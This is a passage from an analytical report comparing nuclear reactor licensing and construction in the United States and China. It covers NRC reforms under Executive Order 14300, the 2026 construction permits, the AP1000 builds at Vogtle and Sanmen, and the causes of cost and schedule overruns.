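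Trump's deadline for the final rules was 23 November 2026. In March the NRC said it was on target (Nuclear News, 2026, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*). By May its chairman, Ho Nieh, conceded that some rules would be late. In September he told Reuters that the work would run "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

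The dates for nearly all the rules that matter most for reactors have slipped. The first column below comes from the NRC's March 2026 list, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The other columns come from *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a pro-reform think tank, which updated it on 1 September.

| Rule | Planned date for the proposal | Date of the proposal | Expected final rule |
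|---|---|---|---|
| Microreactor licensing | 23 March 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 26 January 2027 |
| Environmental review | 9 April 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 8 February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | 20 April 2026 | 16 July 2026 | 26 February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | 30 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 17 February 2027 |
| Security | 18 May 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| Further licensing and oversight changes | 5 June 2026 | 14 September 2026 (expected) | 31 March 2027 |

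The core of the rewrite was almost certainly still in draft when the November deadline passed. The NRC had met the deadline mostly for procedural rules, such as those on hearings, fees and public records. Its first major change to reactor rules under the order came only on 22 October. That change lets companies reuse test data from reactors that the energy or defence departments authorised, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

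White House review accounts for part of the delay. Since February 2025, a separate order has required independent agencies to send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that previously did not review them. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) shows that NRC rules have spent an average of 70 days there. That average includes one rule that was there for almost a year, and the median for the 20 completed reviews is about 50 days. The office normally reviews each rule twice, before and after public comment.

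The environmental rule was at the White House for 104 days, longer than its entire three-month delay. But the NRC was already late with the reactor licensing and siting rule when it sent it to the White House on 20 May, a month after the planned publication date.

Of the unfinished rules, the one on licensing and siting probably matters most for a large reactor. The NRC (2026) proposed in July to let a company begin some early site work as soon as the agency accepts its application, without waiting for a permit. Smaller emergency-planning zones would open up more sites. The environmental rule would narrow what staff have to study. The NRC is also reconsidering the principle behind its radiation limits, which is that any dose carries a risk proportional to its size.

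### Three permits in 2026

Meanwhile the NRC issued three construction permits for advanced commercial reactors, all under the old Part 50. TerraPower, which Bill Gates chairs, plans a 345 MW sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer. TVA plans a 300 MW boiling-water reactor, the BWRX-300, at Clinch River in Tennessee. Dow, the chemical company, plans four 80 MW gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott in Texas to supply its factory with power and steam.

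| | Kemmerer | Clinch River | Long Mott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | March 2024 | May 2025 | March 2025 |
| NRC review began | May 2024 | July 2025 | about May 2025 |
| Final safety evaluation | 1 December 2025 | June 2026 | 30 October 2026 |
| Permit | 4 March 2026 | end of September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Start of review to permit | 22 months | 14 months | about 18 months |
| Application to permit | 23 months | 16 months | 19 months |

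Most of the Kemmerer dates come from Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor* (2026). Those for the other two come from World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) and *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Patel's *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR* (2026) gives the day of the Long Mott permit.

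All three reviews took about half as long as Vogtle's or less, but they aren't quite what Trump asked for. If his 18-month limit runs from the date the company applies, only Clinch River met it, and all three owners still need an operating licence.

The comparison with Vogtle also overstates how much faster the new reviews are, because they were for construction permits, which need only a preliminary design, while Vogtle's was for a combined licence, which needs a nearly complete one. At Clinch River, TVA also already held an early site permit, which settles most questions about a site in advance. The NRC had spent about three and a half years reviewing that permit, from 2016 to 2019, and the 14 months do not include that time.

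The time between the safety evaluation and the permit has become much shorter. It was about three months at Kemmerer and Clinch River, and ten days at Long Mott. The NRC loosened its rules for mandatory hearings in spring 2026, and first used the new hearing format for an advanced reactor at Clinch River in August.

It isn't clear which reform made reviews faster. Nieh calls Trump's order "the catalyst". Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, credits the new mission statement that Congress required, and points out that the Kemmerer review sped up "without major changes to the regulations". Stein is right about the regulations, but the timing fits Nieh's explanation at least as well. The NRC shortened its Kemmerer schedule in July 2025, a year after the ADVANCE Act and two months after the order. The agency completed reviews in 14 to 22 months before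 it had finished rewriting its rules, so attention from managers and a small number of applications may have been enough to speed them up. The new rules could matter more if a dozen companies apply at once.

Only one of the three permits led quickly to construction plans. TerraPower was able to start non-nuclear work at Kemmerer in June 2024, before it had its permit, because its design puts the turbines and heat storage outside the part that the NRC regulates. In March it said nuclear construction would start within weeks. TVA and Dow are no longer waiting for the NRC, but TVA has announced no date for Clinch River and is still negotiating over who would bear the cost of a first reactor. Dow won't consider even a preliminary investment decision until 2027.

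### Is the faster NRC still safe, and still independent?

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a long-standing critic of the NRC, warned when Trump signed the order that compromising the agency's independence would make a serious accident more likely. He later accused the NRC of rushing the Kemmerer evaluation to suit the president's schedule. He also objects to the reactor itself, because its sodium coolant can catch fire and it lacks the heavy containment building that surrounds a conventional reactor.

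The NRC answers that its standards haven't dropped. Nieh told Reuters that the agency would take longer where it had to and "will not issue a decision if it's not safe". He also says much of the technical work for the rewrite began over a decade ago. Stein also thinks the Kemmerer review was rigorous. TerraPower can't load fuel until the NRC has reviewed the finished design.

That last safeguard is real but weaker than it sounds, because TerraPower will already have spent heavily on the plant when it applies to run it, and the commissioners will be under great pressure to approve it. Short reviews alone don't prove that staff missed anything, and nobody outside the agency has shown that they did. The better test will be how many safety questions the NRC left for the operating licence, and whether it requires expensive changes when it answers them.

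The evidence on independence is stronger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security think tank, argued in September 2026 that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because rules now go to the White House for approval. Nieh rejected this, saying that the agency follows the administration's general policy but "we make and we own our regulatory decisions". His distinction has some merit, since the White House office reviews rules and doesn't decide on individual reactors. But the rules determine what NRC staff can demand of an applicant. Trump also fired a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and the remaining commissioners probably know that he could try to fire them too.

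The United States is also reducing outside checks. Trump's order told the NRC to cut its expert safety committee to the legal minimum and to limit the committee's licensing reviews to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule to do this, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported it. Focusing the experts on new designs makes sense if the tenth AP1000 is the same as the ninth, but less sense if the builder has changed a lot in between.

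Even supporters of reform have asked for more openness. Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, spoke to Congress in January about protecting regulatory integrity and public trust. In June she asked the NRC to hold a public meeting of the commissioners on the new rules as a whole, which the commission had originally planned to do. Nieh (2026) replied that the commission had chosen separate staff meetings on each rule instead. Those may well allow more detailed discussion, but they don't require anyone to explain how two dozen changes fit together.

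Rushing new rules also creates a commercial risk. Licensing and building a large reactor takes longer than a president's term, so an owner who applies in 2027 will probably finish under a different administration. If the next president or a court throws out the rushed rules, the owner may face a third set halfway through the project. The ADVANCE Act carries less of this risk because only Congress can repeal it.

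An accident would delay new reactors by far more time than any of these reforms can save. China stopped approving reactors for 19 months after the Fukushima accident, even though it happened in Japan. A country that wants to build dozens of reactors quickly needs a regulator that the public will still believe after something goes wrong.

### How much of the gap is licensing?

Construction time leaves out the initial review, so to give licensing a fair chance of mattering, the clock has to start before first concrete.

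Vogtle 3 spent 46 months in NRC review, another 13 months between the licence and first concrete, and ten years under construction, for a total of 15 years. A Chinese reactor that waits 18 months after State Council approval and takes six years to build needs seven and a half years, about half as long.

Construction accounts for four years of the gap. The other three and a half come before first concrete, so licensing could explain just under half of the gap at most. The true share is probably lower. Excluding the 13 months after the licence, which were not part of the NRC's review, leaves about two and a half years, or a third of the gap. The NNSA also starts its work before the State Council approves a project, so the 18 months understate how long Chinese licensing takes. In addition, Vogtle's owner was preparing the site during much of the NRC review. A quarter to a third of the gap seems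 a reasonable estimate, but it rests mainly on one American project and could easily be off by a year in either direction.

If the NRC can review a large reactor as quickly as it reviewed the three reactors in 2026, most of that share disappears. An 18-month review would have saved Vogtle a little over two years and would be about as long as Haiyang 5's wait. The next AP1000 would still take a decade to build if construction went no faster than at Vogtle.

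## What happened when both countries built the same reactor?

Between 2009 and 2013, companies started building the world's first eight AP1000 reactors, four in China and four in the United States. The Chinese reactors took about nine years each. Two of the American reactors took about ten years each, and the owners abandoned the other two. China paid far less, but it was nearly as slow as the United States, even though it usually builds a reactor in about six years.

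Most of the dates and costs below come from *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (2025) by Spangler, Qin and colleagues, a study for the US Energy Department. Vogtle's planned times come from *Construction Update and Lessons Learned* (Thomason, 2013), a presentation by the plant's operator. Planned times run to commercial operation, which comes a few months after grid connection.

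| Reactor | First concrete | Grid connection | Planned time | Actual time | Cost of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmen 1 | April 2009 | June 2018 | 4.5 years | 9.2 years | 50 billion yuan ($7.3 billion); 32.4 billion yuan planned |
| Sanmen 2 | December 2009 | August 2018 | 4.5 years | 8.7 years | as above |
| Haiyang 1 | September 2009 | August 2018 | 5 years | 8.9 years | not published |
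| Haiyang 2 | June 2010 | October 2018 | 5 years | 8.3 years | not published |
| Vogtle 3 | March 2013 | spring 2023 | 4.7 years | 10.1 years | $32 to $35 billion; $14 billion planned |
| Vogtle 4 | November 2013 | March 2024 | 5 years | 10.3 years | as above |
| V.C. Summer 2 | March 2013 | abandoned in 2017 | 4 to 5 years | none | over $9 billion spent; $9.8 billion planned for a finished plant |
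| V.C. Summer 3 | November 2013 | abandoned in 2017 | 4 to 5 years | none | as above |

China's four reactors took an average of 8.8 years to build and Vogtle's two took 10.2, a gap of 1.4 years. Spangler and colleagues estimate that the pandemic and Westinghouse's bankruptcy together delayed Vogtle by 13 to 16 months. Without those two events, the gap would nearly disappear. But losses on these same American reactors helped cause the bankruptcy, so it wasn't simply bad luck.

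Sanmen and Haiyang belong to different state companies, but all four of their reactors finished about four years late. Chinese crews were building other designs much faster at the time. The most likely explanation is that the AP1000 design was new and unfinished, which slowed everyone who built it. But there were only four sites, so one unlucky project could heavily skew the comparison.

The reactors also differed slightly. American rules required a design that could better withstand an aircraft crash, while China's first AP1000s used the original design.

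### Why did Vogtle cost five times as much?

Vogtle cost about five times as much as the Chinese AP1000s according to Spangler and colleagues' figures, although they describe the difference as an order of magnitude. Their Chinese cost data come only from Sanmen.

*Pathways to Commercial Liftoff*, an Energy Department report by Kozeracki, Vlahoplus and colleagues (2024), puts Vogtle's final cost at about $32 billion, including interest. *2024 Total Cost Projection of Next AP1000* (2024), by the MIT nuclear engineer Koroush Shirvan, puts it at $35 billion. The difference is close to the $3.7 billion that Toshiba, then Westinghouse's parent company, paid the owners so that it could leave the project. That payment reduced the owners' bill but not what the plant cost to build. Both totals are rough because they are scaled up from the accounts of Georgia Power, which owns 45.7% of the new reactors.

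The overnight cost, meaning the construction cost without interest, was about $11,000 per kilowatt at Vogtle and $2,440 at Sanmen. A 16% difference in construction time can't explain a gap that large. Wages and the prices of many materials and services are lower in China. Converting yuan to dollars by what each currency buys at home, instead of by the exchange rate, would narrow the gap but not close it. The AP1000 projects are therefore fair evidence of how a new design delays construction in both countries, but much weaker evidence of what the same work would cost at the same prices.

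### What went wrong

Construction started before the design was finished. The NRC had certified an AP1000 design in 2006 and a revised version in 2011, but certification doesn't require a drawing of every pipe support and cable tray. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, engineers issued thousands of changes after the NRC had licensed the plants. Vogtle's owner had to request 195 licence amendments over almost all of construction, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report*. The engineering company Bechtel audited V.C. Summer and found that the drawings were often impossible to build from.

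Sanmen had the same problem. David Fishman, who follows the Chinese nuclear market at the research firm Nicobar Group, told Power Magazine that redesigns, faulty equipment, poor project management and long safety reviews had all delayed its first reactor. The Fukushima accident in 2011, two years into Sanmen's construction, led to some of the redesign. The accident also delayed Vogtle's licence in Georgia by at least ten months, according to *Vogtle 3 & 4 Challenges Faced & Overcome* (2024) by Echols, then a state utility commissioner. Vogtle's ten years don't include that delay because it came before first concrete.

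The modules caused trouble next. An AP1000 has hundreds of them, and cranes lower the largest, including one that weighs more than 1,000 tonnes, through the open top of the building. Building with modules should save time, because a factory can make the walls while crews dig the foundations. But crews have to install the modules in a strict order, so a late one can stop work on everything after it.

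In the United States, modules arrived late, incomplete or both. Westinghouse changed some designs after work on them had started, and others were impossible to make as drawn. NRC inspectors found inadequate quality assurance at the main factory, in Lake Charles, Louisiana, and some finished modules were held there because their paperwork wasn't in order. Managers at Vogtle eventually gave up on having the factory finish the modules and had it ship them incomplete for crews to finish on site, which lost much of the benefit of building them in a factory. Chinese builders struggled with modules too, mainly because large sections did not fit together accurately enough.

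Only China had to wait for the coolant pumps. An AP1000 has four, sealed inside the cooling circuit, where they are hard to replace. Engineers had to redesign and retest them, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that the new pumps reached Sanmen more than five years after first concrete. Vogtle was four years behind Sanmen, so the American builders benefited from China's earlier discovery of the problem.

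The United States had a harder time with labour because hardly anyone there had built a reactor for 30 years. Vogtle's managers couldn't find enough experienced electricians and welders, so they hired people who had never worked to nuclear standards. By 2020, crews were spending 1.3 to 1.4 hours on work planned to take one hour. They then had to redo much of it. Kozeracki and colleagues report that 40% to 80% of components failed their tests, depending on the period.

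By then the project had changed hands twice. Westinghouse and the construction company Stone & Webster had agreed to build both American plants. In 2015 Westinghouse bought Stone & Webster's business, which put Westinghouse, a reactor designer, in charge of two very large construction sites. Because it had promised largely fixed prices, it had to pay for most of the cost overruns, and it filed for bankruptcy in March 2017.

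SCANA and Santee Cooper abandoned both reactors at V.C. Summer that summer, after learning that finishing them could take until 2023 and bring the total cost to $24 billion. At Vogtle, Southern Nuclear took over management, hired Bechtel to lead construction, and revised the budget from about $17 billion to about $26 billion. About half of Vogtle's eventual cost increase appeared in that one year, which suggests that the original $14 billion estimate was never realistic.

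Energy Secretary Chris Wright attributed Vogtle's troubles to the pandemic, bad planning and supply chain problems, the Associated Press reported. The site had as many as 2,800 positive cases by December 2021, and absences rose sharply. But Spangler and colleagues estimate that the pandemic added only three to six months and about $200 million. When the pandemic began, Vogtle 3 was already more than two years late, and the Chinese reactors at Sanmen and Haiyang had been running since 2018.

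Shirvan has estimated how much time and money the next American AP1000s could save by avoiding each of Vogtle's main problems.

| Problem at Vogtle | Extra cost per kilowatt (2024 dollars) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Licence amendments | $1,600 | 28 months |
| Inexperienced workforce | $1,500 | 30 months |
| Unfinished design | $1,000 | 19 months |
| Late modules and other supply problems | $700 | 12 months |
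| Change of contractor after the bankruptcy | $500 | 10 months |

These delays add up to 99 months, but avoiding them all would save far less, because many happened at the same time. If a module is a year late, a drawing that is six months late may not add any further delay. Shirvan expects the next pair of reactors to take 80 months, about 50 fewer than Vogtle. The delays from licence amendments and from the unfinished design are also hard to separate, since a complete design would have needed far fewer amendments.

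With some smaller savings included, Shirvan estimates that the cost would fall from Vogtle's $15,000 per kilowatt to $8,300, in 2024 dollars. That is still nearly three times what Sanmen cost, after adjusting for inflation. Even if American builders repeated none of Vogtle's mistakes, a little under half of the cost gap with China would remain.

### Vogtle 4 learned from Vogtle 3

Kozeracki and colleagues report figures from Southern that show a clear improvement in the last stages of work. In the table, "NRC go-ahead" means the NRC's finding that the finished plant matches its licence.

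| Stage | Vogtle 3 | Vogtle 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold test to start of hot tests | 191 days | 103 days |
| Hot tests | 94 days | 42 days |
| End of hot tests to NRC go-ahead | 371 days | 88 days |
| NRC go-ahead to fuel loading | 71 days | 20 days |
| Fuel loading to first heat-up | 56 days | 35 days |
| Total | 783 days | 288 days |

Vogtle 4 saved 16 months over these stages. Requests for help from engineers fell by about half, and the NRC spent 19,100 hours on direct inspections, down from 34,400. Kozeracki and colleagues also report that Vogtle 4 was about 20% cheaper than Vogtle 3. That number is less reliable because it depends on how the cost of shared roads, cranes, managers and crews was divided between the two reactors.

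Yet Vogtle 4 took two months longer than Vogtle 3 from first concrete to the grid. If it saved 16 months at the end, it must have lost about 18 before that. Managers often put crews on Vogtle 3 first, so Vogtle 4 waited for workers. About half the electricians also left between the two reactors, so Vogtle 4 lost their experience. Two reactors built side by side with one workforce are a poor test of how much faster a second one can be built.

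### Who caused the overruns?

In *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) try to divide the blame for cost overruns among the parties to a project. They started with two cost models of an American reactor finished in 1987 rather than with Vogtle's accounts. One model is for a well-run project and the other is for a typical one. The typical project cost $1.31 billion more, including interest, and took 98 months to build instead of 72.

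Forsyth and colleagues then used equations to break down the extra cost by cause. Rework accounts for 48% of it, slow work for 30%, extra interest for 18% and late deliveries for 4%. To work out who had made the work slow, they used a 1980 survey of workers at 11 nuclear sites, who reported losing about 24 hours a week to problems such as missing materials and crowded work areas. They also used a productivity figure from Vogtle.

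| Party | Share of extra cost caused | Share of delay caused |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

The regulator's share of the extra cost depends heavily on who is blamed for rework caused by an unfinished design. Forsyth and colleagues blame the regulator for all of it, because the NRC often ordered changes halfway through construction in the 1970s and 1980s. But at Vogtle, Westinghouse and the owners chose to start without a finished design. Assigning that rework to the designers and managers instead would cut the regulator's share to about 5% and raise the designers and managers' share to about 58%.

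The 40% of the delay attributed to suppliers is also uncertain. The equations explain only 16.6 of the 26 months, and Forsyth and colleagues assign the other 9.4 to late deliveries. The subcontractors' share of the cost rises from 26% to 38% if the model assumes they are somewhat less skilled. Forsyth and colleagues call the model a stylised exercise, and the percentages are best read that way. They do fit Vogtle's history in one respect, because both show bad design and management doing more damage than any other cause.

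The model is more useful for understanding contracts. A late drawing can leave a supplier's factory idle and a subcontractor's crew waiting, so they lose money through no fault of their own. Under a fixed-price contract, they can recover that money only by renegotiating or suing. In the model, subcontractors lose $61 million of profit this way and suppliers lose $22 million. At Vogtle, the contractors billed the owners an extra $58 million for excavation. The owners paid half, and the contractors sued for the rest before crews had poured any concrete for the reactor buildings.

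Paying contractors their costs plus a set profit avoids most of these lawsuits but gives them little reason to save money. Forsyth and colleagues recommend that owners employ enough of their own staff to watch the work closely under either kind of contract. This would cost more at the start, and they haven't estimated how much it would save.

Shirvan also co-wrote this study, and both Energy Department reports rely on Shirvan's cost estimates. The four sources broadly agree about Vogtle, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of four independent studies would be.

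### China's second series

China went on to build the CAP1000, which keeps the AP1000's basic design but uses mostly Chinese parts and has modules that are easier to fit together. Builders poured the first concrete for Sanmen 3 in June 2022 and for Haiyang 3 nine days later. By early 2025, construction had started on seven more CAP1000s at Sanmen, Haiyang, Lianjiang, Xudabao and Lufeng.

Spangler and colleagues found that the second series of reactors reached five early construction milestones in 48% less time, on average, than the first. Crews installed the reactor vessel after 547 days instead of 1,249, and put the top on the containment vessel after 797 days instead of 1,641.

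The first series lost much of its time after those milestones, on pumps, tests and reviews, so they couldn't show whether the second series would finish on time. Haiyang 3 has now completed most of that later work. It finished its hot tests in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Hot tests completed at third Haiyang unit* (2026), 49 months after first concrete. Sanmen 1 took 98 months to reach the same point, and Vogtle 3 took about 100.

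Haiyang 3's owner plans to finish it in 2027, which looks very likely. Power Technology reported that Sanmen 1's operators waited ten months after its hot tests to load fuel, and they needed two more to reach the grid. Even if Haiyang 3 were as slow from here, it would join the grid around August 2027, after about five years of construction. The other CAP1000s are due between 2027 and 2029, and it's too early to judge the ones that started last.

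The larger CAP1400 also had a good start. The first one, at Shidaowan, joined the grid in November 2024 after 5.4 years of construction. Spangler and colleagues say China "effectively met" its target, which is a little generous, because the plan was 56 months and the reactor took about 64.

Costs may also be falling, but the evidence is weaker. The budget for Haiyang 3 and 4 is 40 billion yuan, a fifth less than the final cost of Sanmen 1 and 2. It is nearly a quarter more than the original budget for Sanmen 1 and 2, which proved much too low.

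The second series had a finished design, working pumps, Chinese suppliers and crews who had built the reactor before, all at once, so it isn't possible to tell which change helped most. Construction times are unlikely to halve again. Shangwei Liu, who studies China's energy transition, argues in *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* (2025) that Chinese nuclear costs fall over the first few units of a design and then level off. If construction times follow the same pattern, the tenth CAP1000 won't be much faster to build than the third. American builders haven't started a second series, so their largest gain may still be ahead.

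## Why does China build faster?

China builds reactors quickly mostly because its crews and suppliers have had steady work, and probably also because its builders now change designs less once construction has begun. State money and central planning do more to explain why China starts so many reactors than why it finishes them quickly. France also had a state-controlled utility, and its Flamanville 3 reactor still took 17 years. Low wages and Chinese-made parts mainly help explain why each Chinese reactor costs so little. Because China has all of these advantages at once, it's easy to credit its speed to the wrong one.

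### China never slowed down

Between the 1960s and the 1990s, construction times nearly doubled in the United States and doubled in France. They stayed short in China, Japan and South Korea, as Liu showed in *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, a seminar at Harvard. The first Chinese reactors of each new design took longer, but construction times for the rest have stayed about the same.

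Chinese-made parts may not be the main reason China builds reactors faster. The share of a Chinese plant's equipment and materials made in China rose from about 50% in the early 2000s to over 90%, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *What Can the U.S. Learn from Chinese Nuclear Deployment?* Construction times didn't fall over those two decades, as they should have if Chinese-made parts were the main reason. However, newer designs are more complicated, so better supply may have offset the extra work.

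Low wages and weak courts may help China build faster, but a country can build fast without them. Japan built Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in a little over three years in the 1990s, when Japanese wages were close to American ones and opponents of a reactor could go to court.

### How American builders slowed down

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied the costs of 107 American plants. The cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Even the four most widely built reactor designs all became more expensive as companies built more of them, and for three of the four the first plant was the cheapest.

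For one Westinghouse design, 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from the plant itself. The reactor was nominally the same throughout, but regulators kept adding safety rules during construction, so engineers had to redraw plans and crews had to rebuild finished work.

Workers also spent much of their time waiting. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because materials or tools were missing, work areas were overcrowded, or different trades needed the same space. The survey that Forsyth and colleagues used puts the figure lower, at about 60% of a 40-hour week.

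The problem persisted at Vogtle and V.C. Summer, where crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly.

Safety regulation caused some of this, but less than the NRC's critics in the industry often suggest. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase in the containment building's cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site. A bigger factor after 1987 was Westinghouse's decision to give the AP1000 a free-standing steel shell, five times as thick as the older steel liner, so that air could cool it without pumps. The containment's direct costs are 3% to 4% of a plant's total, so this breakdown may not hold for the rest of the plant.

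These findings are mostly about cost, but a crew waiting for a missing pipe loses time as well as money. Nobody seems to have published a similar survey of Chinese workers, so it isn't clear how much less time they waste.

### Why Chinese reactors got cheaper

Liu, He and colleagues provide the best evidence on Chinese costs in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (*Nature*, 2025). They found that overnight costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France. In China, costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since.

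No independent auditor publishes the cost of Chinese reactors, so Liu and colleagues estimated it from news reports, statistical yearbooks, interviews and the environmental assessments that owners must file. They used final costs where they could. At Taishan, for example, the cost rose from about 50 billion yuan to 85 billion. They then removed interest, assuming a rate of 3.5% a year, and converted the results to 2020 dollars. Most Chinese plants build reactors in pairs, and Liu and colleagues assigned the same cost to both reactors in a pair.

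Liu and colleagues warn against comparing costs directly between countries, because exchange rates and inflation distort the comparison. The trend within each country is more reliable, and the tenfold rise in the United States is far too large to be explained by their choice of interest rate. The halving in China is less certain, because China had fewer than ten reactors for most of that period and one or two expensive early plants could account for much of the fall.

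They argue that costs fell mainly because China made more of the parts itself. Until about 2005, China imported reactors while Chinese companies did the civil engineering and learned to make the simpler parts. Between 2005 and 2010, Chinese factories began making safety-critical parts, and companies built about 30 reactors of two domestic types. After the Fukushima accident, China worked with French and American companies on safer designs and developed its own. Some Chinese-made parts, such as tubes and charging pumps, cost half as much as imported ones.

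Liu and colleagues plotted each plant's domestic content against its cost and found that plants with more Chinese parts were clearly cheaper. But the companies calculate domestic content from the value of their contracts, so some of the correlation comes from the calculation itself. Suppose a plant has 10 billion yuan of Chinese contracts and 10 billion of foreign ones, so its domestic content is 50%. If the foreign contracts overrun by 10 billion, the plant costs 50% more and its domestic content falls to 33%, even though Chinese factories made the same parts. Domestic content also rose alongside experience and the number of reactors per site, both of which could cut costs.

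In a later article for the Roosevelt Institute, Liu wrote more cautiously that lower wages, larger factories, cheap finance and subsidies could all explain why Chinese parts are cheaper, and that the data can't separate their effects. In both China and South Korea, costs stop falling once domestic content passes about 75%, so China has probably already gained most of the savings from raising it. China's newer reactor designs have pushed costs up again.

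Chinese companies have also built quickly in Pakistan, the only country to which China has exported reactors. The two Hualong Ones at Karachi took less than six years each. But Liu found that a Hualong One costs about twice as much there as in China, although Pakistani wages are lower.

### Steady orders and experienced crews

A factory that forges pressure vessels needs years of orders to justify its presses and staff. Nye reports that China's national plans have called for six to eight reactor approvals and construction starts a year, and the State Council has recently approved more than that. State companies' performance reviews include these targets. Manufacturers such as Shanghai Electric can therefore expand before they have a contract for every part.

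The Chinese industry association says the country can now build 50 reactors at once, according to Daily Excelsior's *China acquired capacity to build 50 nuclear power reactors simultaneously*. If each took five years, China could complete ten a year, enough to meet the association's forecast of 200 GW by 2040. But China has not yet had 50 reactors under construction at once.

China's orders have not been entirely steady, because China paused approvals after Fukushima and again from 2016 to 2018. Construction times stayed short anyway, probably because crews still had earlier reactors to finish. The American gap lasted more than 30 years, and by the end of it most of the people who had built the last reactors had retired.

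Experience seems to help most early in construction. Liu compared how long Chinese companies took on each stage as they built more reactors. They got faster at putting up the buildings but slower at installing equipment, which varies more between designs and has become more complex. The second reactor in a pair was no faster to build than the first. Overall, experience did little to shorten total construction time.

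This doesn't necessarily conflict with Vogtle, where inexperienced crews were one of the main causes of delay, because nearly all the Chinese companies had built reactors before. Liu's data can show whether a company builds its tenth reactor faster than its fifth, but not how much longer a reactor would take with people who had never built one.

Older American data suggest modest gains from practice. One study that Forsyth and colleagues cite found that both cost and construction time fell by 7% each time an engineering firm doubled the number of plants it had built. A firm going from one plant to eight would save about 20%, which would shorten a ten-year project to about eight years.

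### Building the same plant many times

Fleet construction means building many reactors of one design in parallel, with shared suppliers, crews and procedures. The benefits are partly practical, since finishing sooner also saves money. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) notes that thousands of people and a lot of expensive equipment cost money every day a site is open.

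China builds the Hualong One, the CAP1000 and the CAP1400 at the same time, rather than a single standard reactor, and tries to repeat each design. The EIA reports that China builds reactors in batches of 6 to 10. Breakthrough Institute gives the same numbers but quotes them from a Chinese brokerage, Orient Securities, as advice on how many reactors of one model companies "should" build. The range may therefore be more of a goal than actual practice.

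At a conference in London in September 2026, Ma Yuanhua, the president of State Nuclear Power Technology Corporation, described how fleet construction is supposed to work (Hunt, 2026, *Tips from China's 56-month nuclear construction schedule*). Ma's company is part of the state group that owns the Haiyang plant.

Ma said the hardest part of design was deciding when to stop improving it. Frequent changes disrupt construction, but a design that never changes goes out of date. Ma's company aims to reuse more than 80% of the standard design from one plant to the next, and a design-change board reviews every proposed change. An engineer who wants to move a pipe at one site therefore has to persuade a board that also considers the other sites.

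The company also combines orders from several projects, keeps a backup plan for parts that might arrive late, and moves testing teams and their tools between sites. It uses fixed-price contracts. Such contracts helped bankrupt Westinghouse at Vogtle, but they are less risky when the contractor has a finished design and knows what the last plant cost.

Ma aims to build each reactor in 56 months, with 95% of key construction steps passing inspection the first time. Vogtle's crews had a far lower pass rate. But Ma's numbers are targets, and Zhangzhou 2 and the first CAP1400 both took more than 60 months. Haiyang 3 will be a good test of the schedule, because it would have to join the grid by March 2027 to meet the 56-month target.

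Ma also said that China doesn't have enough certified nuclear welders, or enough technicians who can check a weld without cutting it open. Hunt also reports Ma's warning that factories may not be able to supply critical equipment as fast as new projects need it. This seems to conflict with the industry association's claim about 50 reactors, and Ma's view probably deserves more weight because Ma is closer to the work.

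The next version of the Hualong One has an even shorter target of 54 months. Yicai Global's *China Takes Steps to Speed Up Third-Generation Nuclear Power Rollout* reports that one manufacturer expects to cut its equipment delivery time from nearly 50 months to just over 40. China's two largest nuclear companies, China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) and China General Nuclear (CGN), have long used different technical standards, which forces factories to make different versions of similar parts. The companies began to align their standards in 2017 and still haven't finished.

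The new design should need about a third less installation work in the buildings around the reactor, with 31% less piping and 25% fewer valves, according to *China's Hualong One 2.0 unveils innovations to boost safety, efficiency* (Sun, 2026). Liu found that installation was the stage where practice hadn't helped, so it looks like the right thing to simplify. But the first few units may well be slow, as they were for most of China's earlier designs.

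### State money

Chinese nuclear companies borrow cheaply. They finance 70% to 80% of a typical project with debt, and CNNC pays an average of 3% to 4% interest, according to the Breakthrough Institute. In the United States, the combined cost of debt and equity can reach 9%. The table shows the interest that would build up during construction, as a share of overnight cost, if an owner spent evenly and repaid nothing until the end.

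| Annual cost of money | Six years of construction | Ten years of construction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 9% | 31% | 59% |

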